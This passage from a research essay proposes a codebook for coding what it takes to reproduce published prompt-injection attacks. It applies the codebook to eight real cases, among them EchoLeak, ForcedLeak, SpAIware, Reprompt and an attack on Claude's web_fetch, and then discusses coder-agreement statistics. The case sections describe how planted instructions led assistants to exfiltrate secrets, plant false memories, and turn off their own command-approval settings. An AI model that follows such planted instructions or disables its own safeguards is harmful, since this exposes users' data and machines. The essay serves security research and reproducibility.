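- *Later session*: something planted in one session takes effect in another.
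- *Outside event*: the attack has to wait for something that the tester can't bring about at will, such as a nightly index or a scheduled report.

The coder also records the time in minutes, hours or days if the finder reports it. If the finder gives only a rough estimate, ENISA's bands are a reasonable fallback: under an hour, under a day, under a week, under a month, or longer.

The coder decides what counts as waiting by assuming that one tester plays both attacker and victim and never delays. The time Dana was asleep doesn't count, but the nightly indexing does, because the tester would still have to wait for it. Marlow's code is therefore *outside event*, one night.

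An agent may take forty steps to carry out one instruction, calling the model at each step. Chu's fastest class allows only one call, so it would exclude an attack that works this way. The proposed code is still *one request*, because the tester sends only one message. *Later session* is also broader than Chu's equivalent, because it covers a changed setting or a saved file as well as a write to memory.

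Some attacks also have a deadline. ENISA gives the example of a lost smartcard whose keys the issuer deactivates within days, so an attack that takes a week is useless. An AI product might have a shared link that expires after an hour. The coder notes the deadline beside the duration, since a tester who misses it won't reproduce the effect.

### Set-up, waiting and repeated attempts

Three quantities are easy to confuse in a write-up, and the coding sheet has a separate line for each.

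*Set-up time* is the time needed to create the tenant, buy the licence, link the services and plant the data, which the tester does once. *Waiting time* runs from the attacker's first input to the effect in a single successful attempt. The levels above describe waiting time. *Repeated attempts* are the number of tries a tester should expect to make, which depends on the success rate.

These can combine in different ways. If Marlow obeys the hidden instruction one time in ten and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first passes 95% at *n* = 29. With a set-up time *S* and a waiting time *W*, a tester who has to send a new newsletter every night needs *S* + 29*W*, or about a month. If the newsletter stays in the index and asking Marlow again in a fresh conversation counts as a new attempt, the tester waits only once and needs *S* +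 *W* plus a morning of typing. A coder who recorded only "a month" or "a night" would lose the information needed to tell these cases apart.

Keeping attempts out of the time field has precedents. FIRST excludes both time and the number of attempts from attack complexity. ENISA treats an attack that succeeds on only some cards as one that needs more samples, and it rates samples separately from time.

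The coder does not count research time or the time to a fix. FIRST tells scorers not to consider how anyone identified the flaw, and ENISA rates the estimated time for the minimum attack path, which may differ from the time an evaluator spent. Many write-ups give the dates of the report, the vendor's reply and the repair, and these may be the only dates in the text. If the vendor takes ninety days to repair Marlow, the coder still counts only the one night the attack takes.

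### Why most fields are sets

CVSS metrics and ENISA's factors are both scales. FIRST orders the values within each CVSS metric by severity. For example, Network is the most severe, followed by Adjacent, Local and Physical. Under ENISA's method, if an attack needs several types of equipment, the evaluator by default keeps only the highest rating.

Recording only the highest level doesn't work for a list of things that a tester must have. A phone and a coding tool are separate requirements, and a tester who has one may not have the other. If an attack begins in a coding tool and ends with an approval on a phone, recording only the "highest" level would leave out something the tester needs. Chu makes a similar point about attackers. A malicious operator (whoever deploys the agent) and a malicious supplier expose different parts of the system, so attackers can't be ranked in a single order from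 weak to strong.

The coder therefore records position, tenant configuration and client software as sets, listing every item the attack requires. Most attacks will have only one position, but an attack that needs both a hostile email and a hostile tool server has two.

Some levels have an order. A server that can send active replies can also keep a log. A tester who can return for a later session can hold a conversation, and one who can hold a conversation can send a single request. *Outside event* doesn't fit into that sequence, because the event could happen within a minute or months later. Account counts are ordered only when the roles, tenants and licences match, because ten ordinary accounts can't replace one administrator account.

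### Recording alternative routes

When one of two routes is clearly less demanding, the coder keeps only that one, so the coder needs a rule for comparing them. For example, whether the email or shared-document route to Marlow is easier depends on what the tester already has. The email route needs an outsider with a mailbox, one Marlow account, mail reading switched on and a night's wait. The document route needs a member, and therefore two Marlow accounts in the same tenant, but Marlow reads shared documents immediately and by default.

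One route is less demanding than another only if the harder route requires everything on the easier route's list and something more. Each of Marlow's routes has a requirement that the other lacks, so the coder fills in a complete sheet for each and labels them A and B.

The coder must not combine the easiest entries from each field. For Marlow, that would give an outsider, one Marlow account, a default tenant and no wait, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

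CVSS offers a partial precedent. FIRST allows several Base scores for one flaw when the metrics differ between versions or platforms, and the publisher must supply all the metric values for each score. If the publisher gives only one score, it must be the highest. The codebook has no such rule because requirement profiles don't produce scores that can be ranked.

A route is coded only if there is evidence for that specific route. If the finder demonstrated the email route and only suggested that a calendar invitation might work, the invitation goes in the notes.

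### "Not reported" and "not required"

*Not required* means the attack works without the item. *Not reported* means the write-up doesn't make clear whether the attack needs the item. *None* and *default* are the "not required" codes for their fields, so a coder should never use them just because information is missing.

FIRST makes this distinction for one optional CVSS metric, Safety. If a vendor supplies no value, that doesn't mean the flaw has no safety impact. For missing Threat and Environmental values, CVSS instead assumes the highest severity, which may be a sensible precaution when deciding what to patch. In a requirement profile, assuming the most demanding value could overstate how hard a flaw is to reproduce, and assuming "none" could understate it.

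In an invented set of ten write-ups, four describe an attack that needs a callback server, three describe one that doesn't, and three leave this unclear. If the unclear cases were coded as "none", six of the ten flaws would count as needing no server. If they were coded as "required", only three would. With a separate code for unclear cases, the coder can report that between three and six flaws need no server.

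The rule needs a limit because no finder lists everything an attack didn't need. For example, a write-up of an attack on a web assistant would rarely mention that it didn't need a phone. If the write-up describes every step from input to effect and none of them uses the item, the coder can record *not required* and mark it as an inference. If a step is missing, for example because the finder writes only that "the data was then retrieved", the coder records *not reported* for any item that step might have used.

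The code can apply to part of a field, such as the licence when a finder describes the account but not the plan.

The coder writes "stated" or "inferred" in the coding sheet's "basis" column so that other people can challenge the inferences. ENISA's evaluators often estimate what repeating an attack would take instead of carrying it out in full, and they have to document the estimate and their reasons. FIRST similarly recommends that scorers record their assumptions when they rate a software library without knowing which programs will use it.

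### A blank coding sheet

The coder completes one sheet for each route. *Not reported* is available on every line of the second table.

| About the unit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit label, and common-cause label if any | |
| Product, version and date | |
| Write-ups read | |
| Effect claimed | |
| Route (A, B and so on) | |
| Success rate, if reported | |

| Requirement | Codes | Code chosen | Basis | Supporting passage or note |
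|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | User, member, outsider, host, device | | | |
| Accounts: number | A number, or none | | | |
| Accounts: roles | Ordinary, guest, developer, administrator | | | |
| Accounts: tenants | Same, different, outside the product | | | |
| Accounts: licence | Free, or the named plan | | | |
| Tenant configuration | Default, or any of: feature, connector, seeded data (name each) | | | |
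| Client software | None, or any of: rendering page, logged-in browser, desktop or coding tool, phone | | | |
| Victim's action in the client | None, passive, active | | | |
| Callback server | None, logging, active replies; add permitted domain if needed | | | |
| Elapsed time: waiting | One request, one conversation, later session; add outside event if needed; duration and any deadline | | | |
| Elapsed time: set-up | Duration | | | |
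| Elapsed time: repeated attempts | Number of attempts | | | |

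## What did eight published attacks require?

The eight attacks coded here worked against real products and became public between August 2024 and July 2026. Three targeted workplace assistants, one targeted a coding tool, and four targeted consumer chat assistants. The selection favours contrast. It includes attacks that arrive by message, email, web form, web page, link and file, and one flaw that a researcher first noticed by typing to the product. Its proportions therefore can't be used to estimate those among AI vulnerabilities in general.

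The codes are judgements under the proposed rules, and no finder or vendor has endorsed them. Six cases are coded from the finder's own write-up. The codes for ForcedLeak are based on press reports of Noma Security's research, and those for the attack on Claude are based partly on two independent summaries. In these two cases, "not reported" means that the accounts cited don't include the detail, though the finder's own post may.

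### Workplace assistants

Slack AI answers employees' questions by searching their company's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an employee who keeps a secret access key in a private channel. A colleague creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When the employee asks Slack AI for the key, it reads both messages and follows the instruction, replying with a fake error message and a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the colleague's server.

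The attacker is a *member*, since he needs access to the workspace to post the instruction. SC Media also describes him as an insider who shares a workspace with the victim. Reproducing the attack takes two ordinary accounts in one tenant, because PromptArmor claims that the attacker obtains data from a channel he can't open. A tester could carry out every step from a single login, but that would only show that Slack AI can return a user's own key to him.

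Slack raised a related objection on 19 August 2024, during the disclosure. It called the evidence insufficient because the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which every member of the workspace may read. To avoid this objection, a tester has to put the key in a private channel before starting, so the configuration code is *seeded data*. PromptArmor does not report whether someone also has to switch on a *feature*. It calls Slack AI a feature built on top of Slack but does not explain whether a new workspace includes it.

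The client is a *rendering page*, and the victim's action is "active". Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about such attacks, likewise notes that the private data is sent when the user clicks the link. The callback code is *logging* because, in PromptArmor's write-up, the attacker reads the key in his server's logs. One question to Slack AI triggers the reply, so the time code is *one request*. PromptArmor doesn't say how soon Slack AI can find a new message, so the tester may also have to wait for an *outside event* such as indexing.

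PromptArmor's post also describes a second demonstration, in which Slack AI shows a phishing link when an employee asks about a manager's messages. That is a different effect, so it is a separate unit, and the table below leaves it out. PromptArmor also argues that an attacker might not need to be in Slack, because Slack AI began reading uploaded files on 14 August and an employee could upload a poisoned document. This would change the position to *outsider*, but PromptArmor ran its tests before that date, so the idea goes in the notes. PromptArmor published the post on 20 August, and SC Media reports that Slack announced a patch the next day.

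EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles the invented attack on Marlow. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Labs sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and put an image in its reply. The image's address contained the most sensitive information available to Copilot, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically.

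Ravia says the email could come from any sender, which makes the attacker an *outsider*. A tester needs one ordinary account with Copilot and one outside mailbox. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the same flaw, also describes a remote attack in which someone with no login sends a single email.

The configuration code takes more interpretation. Ravia says that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, which doesn't quite mean that the attack needs no optional setting. But he also explains that Copilot searches the user's mailbox and files as part of its normal work, so the coder can infer that no *feature* or *connector* is necessary. Reproducing the attack does require *seeded data*. An empty tenant might still leak the names of the user and the organisation, which Copilot has in advance, but Ravia claims the theft of sensitive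 and proprietary information, so a tester has to add some to the tenant.

The client is a *rendering page*, and the victim's action is "passive" because the victim only asks a question. The attack works in a single-turn conversation, so the time code is *one request*. As with Slack AI, the write-up does not report how long it takes for a new email to become retrievable.

Aim Labs found more than one way to get the data out:

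- In the earliest version, the employee had to click a link. The final version needs the same items without the click.
- Another version sent the image request through the attacker's own SharePoint site. It needed an extra tenant, and the employee had to accept an invitation to the site.
- The final version used a Microsoft Teams address that fetched outside pages on request, so the employee had nothing to click or accept.

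Both earlier versions require more, so the coder keeps only the final one. Its callback code is just *logging* because the tester doesn't need a *permitted domain*. Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The list included the Teams address but not the attacker's server, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

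Aim Labs reported the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

ForcedLeak got past the same kind of list in a different way. Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building AI agents that work on sales and customer records. It can be used alongside Web-to-Lead, which turns entries in a public web form into "leads", or records of possible customers. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in such forms. Researchers at Noma Security put an instruction in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent also collected the email addresses of other leads. It then placed them in the address of an image (Willison, 2025).

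The attacker is an *outsider* and needs no account because the form is public, but the tester needs an account to play the employee. The configuration code is *feature* plus *seeded data*. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the flaw affected only organisations with Web-to-Lead enabled. The seeded data is the leads that the tester needs to steal. The client is a *rendering page*, the victim's action is "passive", and the time code is *one request*. Any delay before the agent can read a new lead is not reported.

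The callback code is *logging* plus *permitted domain*. Noma paid $5 for an expired domain that Salesforce's content security policy still listed. A domain has one owner at a time, so nobody else could then repeat the attack as published without Noma's help or a second lapsed domain on the list. Neither the price nor the CVSS score of 9.4 out of 10 that Paganini gives shows how hard this makes the attack to repeat.

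Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses by 8 September, and Noma published on 25 September, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. Salesforce has also re-secured the expired domain (The Hacker News, 2025).

### A coding tool

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, an August 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack (CVE-2025-53773) on Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Copilot normally asks the developer for approval before it runs a command, but it could write to files in the project without asking, including the file that contains its own settings. An instruction hidden in the project made Copilot switch off the approvals and then run a command. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator,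 a harmless way to show that an attacker could run other programs too. The attack doesn't require any data to leave the victim's machine.

The position code, *host*, is inferred. Rehberger planted the instruction in a source file because that was easiest to test, and the person most obviously able to do that is whoever publishes the project. He says a web page or a GitHub issue would also work. Anyone who can write an issue is an *outsider*, so that route would require less privilege, but it belongs in the notes because his demonstration used a file.

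MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official CVE record, lists the attack vector as Local. Local is a broader category than the position code *device*, so it does not imply that code. The record also says that the attack requires user interaction but no privileges. These values fit the demonstration, in which the developer has Copilot work on the poisoned file. The coding classes this interaction as "passive" because the developer approves nothing.

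Rehberger is unusually clear about configuration. The setting that turns off approvals was experimental, but he notes that it was present by default and that he had neither installed a special version nor put VS Code into an experimental mode. The attack is coded *default* because it turns on the setting itself before the command runs, so the tester doesn't have to.

The client is a *desktop or coding tool*, and the callback code is *none*, because the calculator opens on the tester's screen. Rehberger also shows Copilot downloading malware that connects the machine to a remote control server. Reproducing that would take a server, but the claim of code execution doesn't depend on it.

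The time code is *one request* because Rehberger reports that Copilot stopped asking for approval immediately, although a changed setting can point to *later session*. He also made a version with invisible instructions, which he found much less reliable. The coder classifies the version with visible instructions and notes the other beside it. The post gives no success rate for either.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. He credits two other researchers with finding it independently, and Microsoft told him it was already tracking the issue. All of this counts as one unit.

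The vulnerability database GCVE lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. Rehberger ran his demonstration in VS Code, which is a different program. A tester who relied on the version range alone might install the wrong editor, so the product line on the coding sheet needs some care.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that tracks discussion of the flaw, includes a November 2025 social media post by a researcher who claims to have bypassed the fix and says Microsoft has since repaired the bypass under CVE-2025-64660. The post doesn't describe the path, so a coder can't tell from it whether the bypass is a new unit or a rewording of the old attack.

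### Consumer assistants

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that Rehberger disclosed in September 2024. It takes what the user writes after the attack, whereas most of the attacks so far take data that already exists. The user has ChatGPT's Mac app read a hostile website, where an instruction causes ChatGPT to save a false "memory", a note that it carries into later conversations. From then on, ChatGPT includes an image in its replies, and the request for that image sends the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker's server.

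The attacker is a *host*, and the tester needs one ordinary ChatGPT account. ChatGPT's memory feature has to be on. Rehberger explains how to turn it off but never mentions having to turn it on, so the configuration code, by inference, is *default*. The tester doesn't need *seeded data* because they can type something secret after the attack has begun.

No client level fits this attack perfectly. The closest code is *desktop or coding tool*, even though the attack doesn't read local files or run commands. A *rendering page* is not enough because OpenAI had already added a check to ChatGPT's web version that blocked images from suspicious addresses. The check ran in the client, and the Mac app lacked it. The coder should write "Mac app without the image check" beside the code. Rehberger notes that the Android app shipped with the same weakness, so a phone might have worked too, but his demonstration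 used a Mac.

The victim's action is coded *passive* and the callback *logging*. Rehberger says the same channel could technically deliver new instructions, but the theft he shows doesn't need them. The time code is *later session* because he claims the theft continues in new conversations. The tester can open a new conversation at once, so this code doesn't imply a long wait.

Rehberger's original wording stopped working in July 2024, and he found a replacement that followed the same path, so this is still one unit. OpenAI blocked the theft in September with version 1.2024.247 of the app, but websites could still plant memories. Rehberger had reported that problem separately in May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A coder who disagreed could treat the planted memory as a shorter unit that needs no callback server.

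Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's consumer product Copilot Personal, starts with a link to Copilot's real website. Such a link can contain a question, which Copilot answers as soon as the page opens. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link whose question sends Copilot to the attacker's server. The server replies with a request for a piece of information and the next address to visit, and Copilot continues from there. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* reported that the stolen data included the user's name, location and details from past chats.

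Anyone who can send a link can start the attack, so the attacker is an *outsider*. The tester can open the link himself and needs only a Copilot Personal account, not a mailbox. Varonis stresses that the victim doesn't need plugins or connectors and that the link uses a default function. The configuration code is still *seeded data*, because the account must contain past chats for their details to leak.

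The client is coded as *logged-in browser* because the attack starts outside Copilot, in whatever message carried the link, and reaches a session that the victim already has open. A program that only sends questions and saves replies could submit the same words but would not reproduce the click. The code is debatable because the codebook reserves that level for sessions on other sites, and this session belongs to the product itself. The victim's action is coded as *active*.

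The callback code is *active replies* because Copilot would stop after the first address if the server returned an empty page. The time code is *one request*, regardless of the number of stages, because the victim clicks once and the theft continues even if he closes the chat. Varonis also describes an earlier test in which Copilot sent a harmless test phrase to a web address. That test needs only a logging server, but the test doesn't show the theft of a series of personal details.

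Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, according to BeyondMachines. The flaw did not affect the business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a tester with a company licence could not have reproduced it. EchoLeak, in turn, could not have been reproduced with a consumer account. Coders therefore have to record the exact edition of the product each attack was carried out on.

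The most recent case also relies on a server that responds to each step. In July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) demonstrated an attack on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat assistant, which can read web pages with a tool called `web_fetch`. Anthropic had restricted the addresses the tool could visit so that a hostile page couldn't simply tell Claude to put private data in a new address and go there. Willison (2026) explains that the tool could visit addresses the user had typed or a web search had returned. The restriction left a gap because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already read.

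Paul's website posed as a security check and asked Claude to identify its user by following links, one letter at a time, so the order of the requests spelled out the answer. By the time Claude had finished its reply, the server had the user's name, employer and home town. The site served this page only to requests labeled as coming from Claude, so a person who opened the same address saw nothing unusual.

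The attacker is a *host*, and a tester needs one ordinary account. Paul deliberately looked for an attack that needed no experimental settings, code execution or specialised add-on tools, which rules out *feature* and *connector*. The attack requires *seeded data*, because Claude must have learned the user's employer and home town from earlier conversations. Paul explains that Claude summarises recent conversations once a day and can also search old ones on demand. A tester who relied on the summary might wait a day, but this counts as set-up time because the data must be there before the attack begins.

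The client code is inferred to be *none*, because Claude's tool requests the pages and the user's browser is not involved in sending the data. In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, by contrast, the data leaves only when a browser tries to load an image. The victim's action is "passive". Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to summarise the site.

The callback code is *active replies* because the server has to offer new links that continue from the letters chosen so far. Preparing all the pages in advance would be impractical, since five-letter names alone have 26⁵ possible spellings, or about 11.9 million. It also wouldn't change the code, because the page returned would still depend on the request. *Permitted domain* doesn't apply despite Anthropic's restrictions, because the tester also plays the victim and can make any address acceptable by typing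 it. The time code is *one request* because the user sends only one message, even though Claude visits many pages.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. By 15 July 2026, it had fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it reads.

### A flaw that began with a typed prompt

The DeepSeek case comes closest to ordinary scanning, because it began with one message from one account. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how Rehberger asked the chatbot to list examples of cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in a web page someone else is using. DeepSeek wrote the list, and the chat page ran one example as code instead of displaying it as text.

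So far, Rehberger had attacked only himself. To turn the fault into an attack on someone else, he put an instruction in a text file and uploaded it to DeepSeek, as a victim might do with a stranger's document. The reply again contained code that the page ran, and this time the code read the session token, a string the browser stores to keep the user logged in. Anyone who obtains the token can take over the account.

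The uploaded file is the unit to code. Its author is an *outsider*, and the tester needs one ordinary account. The configuration code is *default*, by inference, because Rehberger simply uses the upload function and the token exists as soon as the user logs in. The client is a *rendering page*, because a program that saved the reply as text would not run the hostile code. The victim's action is *active*, because the victim must choose and upload the attacker's file. The time code is *one request*.

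The callback code is *logging*, by inference, because the claimed effect decides the code. Rehberger claims an account takeover, and the attacker can't take over the account without receiving the token. His demonstration only displays the token in a pop-up in the victim's own browser, and he leaves sending it elsewhere to the reader. If he had claimed only that hostile code can read the token, no server would be necessary.

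The typed prompt deserves a separate row in the table because its requirements are simpler, but it doesn't count as a ninth unit. Its position code is *user* and its callback code is *none*. It still needs a *rendering page*, which is how Rehberger noticed the fault.

DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with Rehberger. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024) dates the patch to 9 December 2024.

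### The codes side by side

A dagger (†) marks an inference. The table omits licences because the cited accounts don't name the plan a tester would need for any of the eight attacks.

| Case | Attacker position | Accounts | Tenant configuration | Client software and victim's action | Callback server | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI (2024) | Member | Two ordinary, same tenant | Seeded data; feature not reported | Rendering page; active | Logging | One request; outside event not reported |
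| EchoLeak (2025) | Outsider | One ordinary, one outside mailbox | Seeded data† | Rendering page; passive | Logging | One request; outside event not reported |
| ForcedLeak (2025) | Outsider | One ordinary† | Feature, seeded data† | Rendering page; passive | Logging†, permitted domain | One request†; outside event not reported |
| GitHub Copilot (2025) | Host† | One ordinary† | Default | Desktop or coding tool; passive | None | One request† |
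| SpAIware (2024) | Host | One ordinary† | Default† | Desktop or coding tool; passive | Logging | Later session |
| Reprompt (2026) | Outsider | One ordinary | Seeded data† | Logged-in browser†; active | Active replies | One request |
| Claude `web_fetch` (2026) | Host | One ordinary† | Seeded data† | None†; passive | Active replies† | One request |
| DeepSeek, uploaded file (2024) | Outsider | One ordinary† | Default† | Rendering page; active | Logging† | One request† |
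| *DeepSeek, typed prompt only* | User | One ordinary | Default† | Rendering page; none | None | One request |

A callback server is the most common requirement, needed by seven of the eight units. The GitHub Copilot attack doesn't need one because its effect is visible on the victim's own machine. Five of the seven servers only have to keep a log. The servers for Reprompt and the attack on Claude have to respond, because those attacks extract information in steps.

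Seven of the eight attacks also need a particular kind of client. Four of these need only a page that displays links or images or runs code from the reply. Readers can easily miss this requirement because the finder was probably already using such a page and had no reason to mention it in the write-up. Only the attack on Claude would work with a program that just saves text, and the tester still needs a website and an account with some history.

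The attacker does not start as the product's own user in any of the eight units. Four attackers are outsiders, three are hosts and one is a member. Six units still need only one account. The number of accounts is a poor measure of how much the attacker has to control, because a web page, a public form or a link can carry the instruction without a second login.

Five units require *seeded data*, and all five involve stealing something the victim had already stored. The three *default* cases don't need it, because the GitHub Copilot attack steals nothing, SpAIware takes what the user types later, and DeepSeek creates the session token at login. An empty test account would therefore be adequate for these three but would hide the claimed effect of the other five.

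Elapsed time varies least across the eight attacks. Seven are coded *one request*, and the eighth, SpAIware, needs a second conversation. But the three workplace attacks might each involve a wait before the assistant can find the planted text, so between zero and three attacks need an *outside event*. One or two need a *feature*, depending on the default settings of a new Slack workspace.

Any two of the eight profiles differ in at least two fields. GitHub Copilot and SpAIware have the same position, accounts, configuration and client, but SpAIware also requires a logging server and a later session. Reprompt and the attack on Claude differ only in position and client. If the victim's action is ignored, ForcedLeak and the DeepSeek upload differ only in configuration and the permitted domain, and Slack AI and EchoLeak differ only in position and accounts, provided that Slack AI needs no extra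 feature.

Two versions of EchoLeak differ in only one field. The early version requires the victim to click a link, which the final version replaces with an image that needs no click. Both send the same kind of data to the same kind of server. A coder who read only the first half of Ravia's post would record "active" instead of "passive".

The accounts cited also give no success rate for any of the eight attacks, so the number of attempts is unreported for all of them. PromptArmor writes of a "high likelihood" that Slack AI will follow a planted instruction, and Ravia reports that a long email covering many subjects made retrieval more likely, but neither gives a figure. Success rates are now hard to measure because all eight vendors' fixes are in place, and most of these products run on the vendor's servers, where a tester can't install an older version.

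## Would two coders assign the same codes?

Nobody has yet tested the proposed codebook with two independent coders. The eight attacks above were each coded once, and many of their codes are inferences that another reader could dispute. Studies of similar work suggest that coders would disagree fairly often, partly because write-ups omit details and partly because people apply the same rule differently to the same facts. Disagreement needs to be measured carefully, because the simplest measure can give a good score even when the coding is poor.

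### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of units that both coders code the same way. Suppose two coders read 50 write-ups and decide whether each attack needs a callback server. The example excludes write-ups that are unclear on this point, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Coder B: needed | Coder B: not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: needed** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
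| **Coder A: not needed** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 44 | 6 | 50 |

The coders agree on 40 + 2 = 42 units, or 84%. But each of them answers "needed" 88% of the time, so they would often agree even if neither had read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from the agreement that would occur if both coders kept their overall proportions but handed out the codes at random:

- Both say "needed": 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744
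- Both say "not needed": 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144
- Total agreement by chance: 0.7888

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (0.84 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.0512 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.24 is poor.

Kappa is low because most of the attacks need a server. If the coders had agreed on 21 attacks that need a server and 21 that don't, with the same eight disagreements split evenly, raw agreement would still be 84%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would be 0.68. In the table above, coder A found six attacks that need no server, and coder B agreed on only two of them. The coding is therefore close to useless for these rare cases, which matter most to anyone asking what a scanner without a callback server could have found.

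Real data will probably resemble the lopsided table, since seven of the eight published attacks need a callback server. With so few attacks, a single code can also change kappa a lot. The GitHub Copilot attack is the one coded as not needing a server, but a second coder might treat the malware download as its effect and code it as needing one. Raw agreement would then be seven out of eight, and kappa would be exactly 0 because the second coder would have given all eight attacks the same code. If the second coder instead agreed about Copilot but decided that the DeepSeek attack needs no server, raw agreement would be the same, but kappa would be 0.6.

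Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the 50 write-ups, the observed disagreement is 8/50 = 0.16. The expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn at random from all 100 (88 "needed" and 12 "not needed") differ, which is 2 × 88 × 12 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.213. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.213 = 0.25, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible, though, because it also works with three or more coders and when some coders skip some units.

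*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) includes its reviewers' votes, so the same calculation can be done on a real case. SkillSecurer is a scanner for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an AI agent can do. Three reviewers judged 100 of its findings. They confirmed 68 unanimously and 16 by two votes to one, and rejected 13 by two to one and 3 unanimously. On average, two reviewers agreed on 81% of the findings. Alpha is only about 0.32, because 83% of all votes were to confirm.

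When a field is a set, two coders can partly agree, as when one records *feature* and the other records *feature* plus *seeded data*. Alpha can also weight some disagreements less than others, which requires somebody to decide how much a partial match should count. It is simpler to turn each level into a separate yes/no question, such as "does the attack need seeded data?", and calculate agreement on each.

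### What the write-ups leave out

Coders can't agree on a fact if the write-up leaves it out. Attempts to reproduce ordinary software flaws show how often public accounts are incomplete. In *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that CVE entries, vendor advisories, patches and sample exploits each contain only some of the necessary information, and rarely give all the preconditions or a reliable test of success. They cite a 2018 study in which Mu and colleagues had 43 analysts spend more than 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 publicly reported Linux memory vulnerabilities, an average of about ten hours each.

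More recent attempts use LLM agents. He and colleagues report that CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs, or 51%. Their own system, TAILOR, was tested on 200 CVEs chosen to emphasize complicated cases. It reproduced 59.24% of the flaws in web applications and 44.19% of those in traditional software, which works out to 93 of 157 and 19 of 43. The two systems were tested on different sets of flaws, so their rates aren't comparable. A failed run could also mean that either the public information or the agent was inadequate.

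The causes of failure are more useful to a coder than the rates. With traditional software, the difficulty is usually rebuilding the right version and its dependencies. A web application can be running but still not ready for the attack. For example, an access-control flaw described by He and colleagues needs one user to create a resource before another user tries to open it. They also cite earlier work in which complex service configuration and missing login information made agents much less successful.

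Those gaps fall under the codebook's fields for accounts, tenant configuration and seeded data. These are likely to be the fields where one coder infers a value and the other writes "not reported". For example, PromptArmor doesn't explain whether a new Slack workspace includes Slack AI. A coder who has used Slack AI might fill that in from memory, while one who hasn't would write "not reported".

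TAILOR handles the gaps by filling in a profile before it attempts an attack. The profile lists the preconditions, the expected effect and, for web flaws, hints about logins, sessions, tokens, data and the people involved. It overlaps a good deal with the coding sheet, but TAILOR can test its profile on a running copy of the software, which a coder reading about a hosted assistant usually can't do.

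### Different readings of the same facts

Even with a complete write-up, two coders would not always assign the same codes. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users each score four written descriptions of common flaws under version 3.1.

One description was of a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which hostile code sits on a web page and runs for everyone who visits. In its published examples, FIRST classifies this kind of flaw as requiring user interaction because the victim has to open the page, and 58% of the participants agreed. But the researchers note that one could also argue that it requires none, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade the victim directly. Coders will have the same problem with the line for the victim's action, where "passive" and "none" are easy to confuse. For example, Dana only asked for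 a summary of her mail, and some coders would code that as "none".

For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% of the participants chose Network as the attack vector and 30% chose Local. The Scope metric, which records whether an attack affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's security authority, split them roughly 60 to 40 on every flaw where the researchers examined it. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope would get you "10 coin tosses". (CVSS 4.0 has dropped the metric.)

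These results probably overstate how much scorers disagree on a typical metric, because the researchers chose metrics that experienced scorers had complained about. But they also left out privileges required and attack complexity, because both depend heavily on knowing the product. Those are the version 3.1 metrics closest to the codebook's accounts and tenant configuration fields, so the study gives little reassurance about the fields where agreement is most in doubt.

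People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 had a different severity level. Since several metrics feed into one severity level, these figures don't measure how often participants changed their answer on any single metric.

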